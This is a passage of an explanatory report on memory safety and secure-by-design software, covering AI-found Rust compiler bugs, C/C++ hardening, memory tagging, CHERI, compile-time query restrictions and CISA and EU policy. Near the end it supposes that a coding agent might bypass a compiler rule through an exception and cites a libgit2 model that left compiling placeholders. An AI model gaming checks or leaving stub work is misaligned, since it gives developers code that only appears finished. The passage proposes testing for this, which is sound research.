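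Rust's guarantee also depends on its compiler and standard library, and AI searches have found flaws in both. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft researchers found with a research version of MDASH. Some let a program with no `unsafe` code of its own cause a memory error, because the library uses `unsafe` code internally. For example, some of that code was safe only if a function supplied by the programmer behaved correctly.

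In December 2026 Anthropic published a flaw in the Rust compiler that had existed for more than seven years. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the flaw let a five-line program in safe Rust read memory after releasing it. Claude found this and dozens of other counterexamples while trying to prove that safe Rust code is safe. The counterexamples show that safe Rust's guarantee is not absolute, but not that ordinary programs often trigger such flaws. Correcting the compiler or library once also protects every program rebuilt with it, whereas developers have to fix a missing length check in C wherever it occurs.

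### Hardening C and C++ instead

Companies will keep large amounts of C and C++ for years. In the talk *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026), an engineer on Google's memory-safety team, suggested that the move to memory safety could be complete in 2060, or in 2035 if AI makes software development 10 to 100 times faster, and put question marks on both dates.

One low-overhead measure is a standard library that checks that indexes are within bounds. Google has enabled such a version of the C++ library, so the library checks even the common `v[i]`. According to Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* (2024), Google is also moving code to "Safe Buffers", which replace bare pointers with types that keep a length, and expects this to make later translation easier. But the checks protect only code that uses these types, and Slashdot quotes Google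 as accepting that C++ "will not become fully memory-safe".

C programmers can add bounds annotations that tell the compiler which variable holds an array's length, so that it can insert a check. Someone has to add them throughout the program, and a wrong annotation can stop a correct program or leave an overflow undetected. AI tools could do much of this work, though a model would have to infer the right length from code that may be wrong.

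None of these checks prevents use-after-free, which Rebert calls a remaining gap. Fil-C, a compiler that makes C programs memory-safe as they run, covers it, but two well-known programmers whom Rebert quotes estimate that it requires between one and four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. That might be practical on a server with spare capacity, but probably not on a phone.

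Hardware can also help catch memory errors. With memory tagging, the processor gives each small block of memory a tag and stores a matching tag in every pointer to it. Releasing the block changes its tag, so an old pointer no longer matches and the program stops. Because tags are short, a wrong one can match by chance, about once in 16 random attempts with the four-bit tags on Arm processors. Tagging also requires a processor that supports it. Arvinte and Cornelius recommend Intel's version for code that controls hardware, where safe Rust is often impossible, though Intel has an interest in selling it.

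CHERI, a processor design that stores bounds with each pointer, can protect old C code that a company cannot change. Rebert warns that hardware protection against use-after-free still slows prototypes considerably. CHERI would remain useful even after AI rewrote large amounts of code in safer languages, because operating systems, firmware and links to C libraries would still need unsafe operations. Rewriting a browser's JavaScript engine in Rust would not remove every memory-safety flaw, because the engine produces machine code that Rust's compiler does not check.

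### Interfaces that refuse joined strings

Ubuntu, a version of Linux, now uses Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm`. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that these tools drew 44 security advisories, none for memory errors. The switch to Rust provided the memory safety its supporters promised, but the tools still had many other flaws.

Rust accepts a database query made from joined strings as readily as Python does, unless the library requires query text that is fixed when the programmer writes the code:

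```rust
fn query(text: &'static str, values: &[&str]) { /* ... */ }

// Accepted: fixed text, with the name supplied separately
query("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", &[name]);

// Rejected by the compiler: the program builds this text as it runs
query(&format!("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '{name}'"), &[]);
```

The marker `'static` requires text that lasts for the whole run of the program, as fixed text does. The text that `format!` builds is temporary, so the second call doesn't compile, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A programmer can bypass the rule by deliberately never releasing the text's memory, but reviewers or automatic checks can look for that.

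Google enforces rules of this kind across the company as part of Safe Coding. For example, a function that writes to a web page accepts only a special HTML type, which the program gets from a library that escapes ordinary text. Google credits Safe Coding with eliminating cross-site scripting as a class of flaw, but it gives no counts to support the claim, and no outside study appears to have checked it. If the claim is right, such interfaces could help AI-written code most with cross-site scripting, since models fail more than four-fifths of Veracode's tasks for that flaw.

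Adapting an established codebase can take considerable work, because developers have to convert every old call and provide a reviewed exception for the few queries with parts that vary, such as a column chosen by the visitor. An agent that meets a compiler error might use the exception instead of fixing the query, much as the libgit2 model left placeholders that compiled. Researchers could test this by giving agents the ETH Zurich web tasks with libraries that reject queries built by joining strings, then counting the remaining injection flaws and the attempts to bypass the rule.

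### What governments ask of software makers

The US National Security Agency has advised organisations to move from C and C++ to languages such as Rust, Java or Swift, according to ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*. In December 2023, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom asked software makers to publish memory-safety roadmaps, which are plans for removing memory errors from their products. CISA later set January 1, 2026 as the date for publishing them. Curtail, a security company, notes that this guidance is not law but expects it to influence what the US government buys.

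There appears to be no public count of how many makers met the date. In August 2026, when CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from the previous two fiscal years, it told makers to eliminate common types of flaw and was still asking for roadmaps for those that remained. Zorz (2026) writes in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that too many companies have moved too slowly. In CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Injection and faulty access control are among the recurring problems, so a roadmap that covers only memory safety would leave out much of what attackers use.

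CISA may also have less capacity to press the companies. In October 2026 it was still recovering from major staff cuts, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. The two officials who led its campaign for safer products, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have left and started their own organisation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reports that they had helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products.

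OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products since September 11, 2026. The law does not require any particular programming language, so a manufacturer can keep using C if it meets the security requirements in another way.
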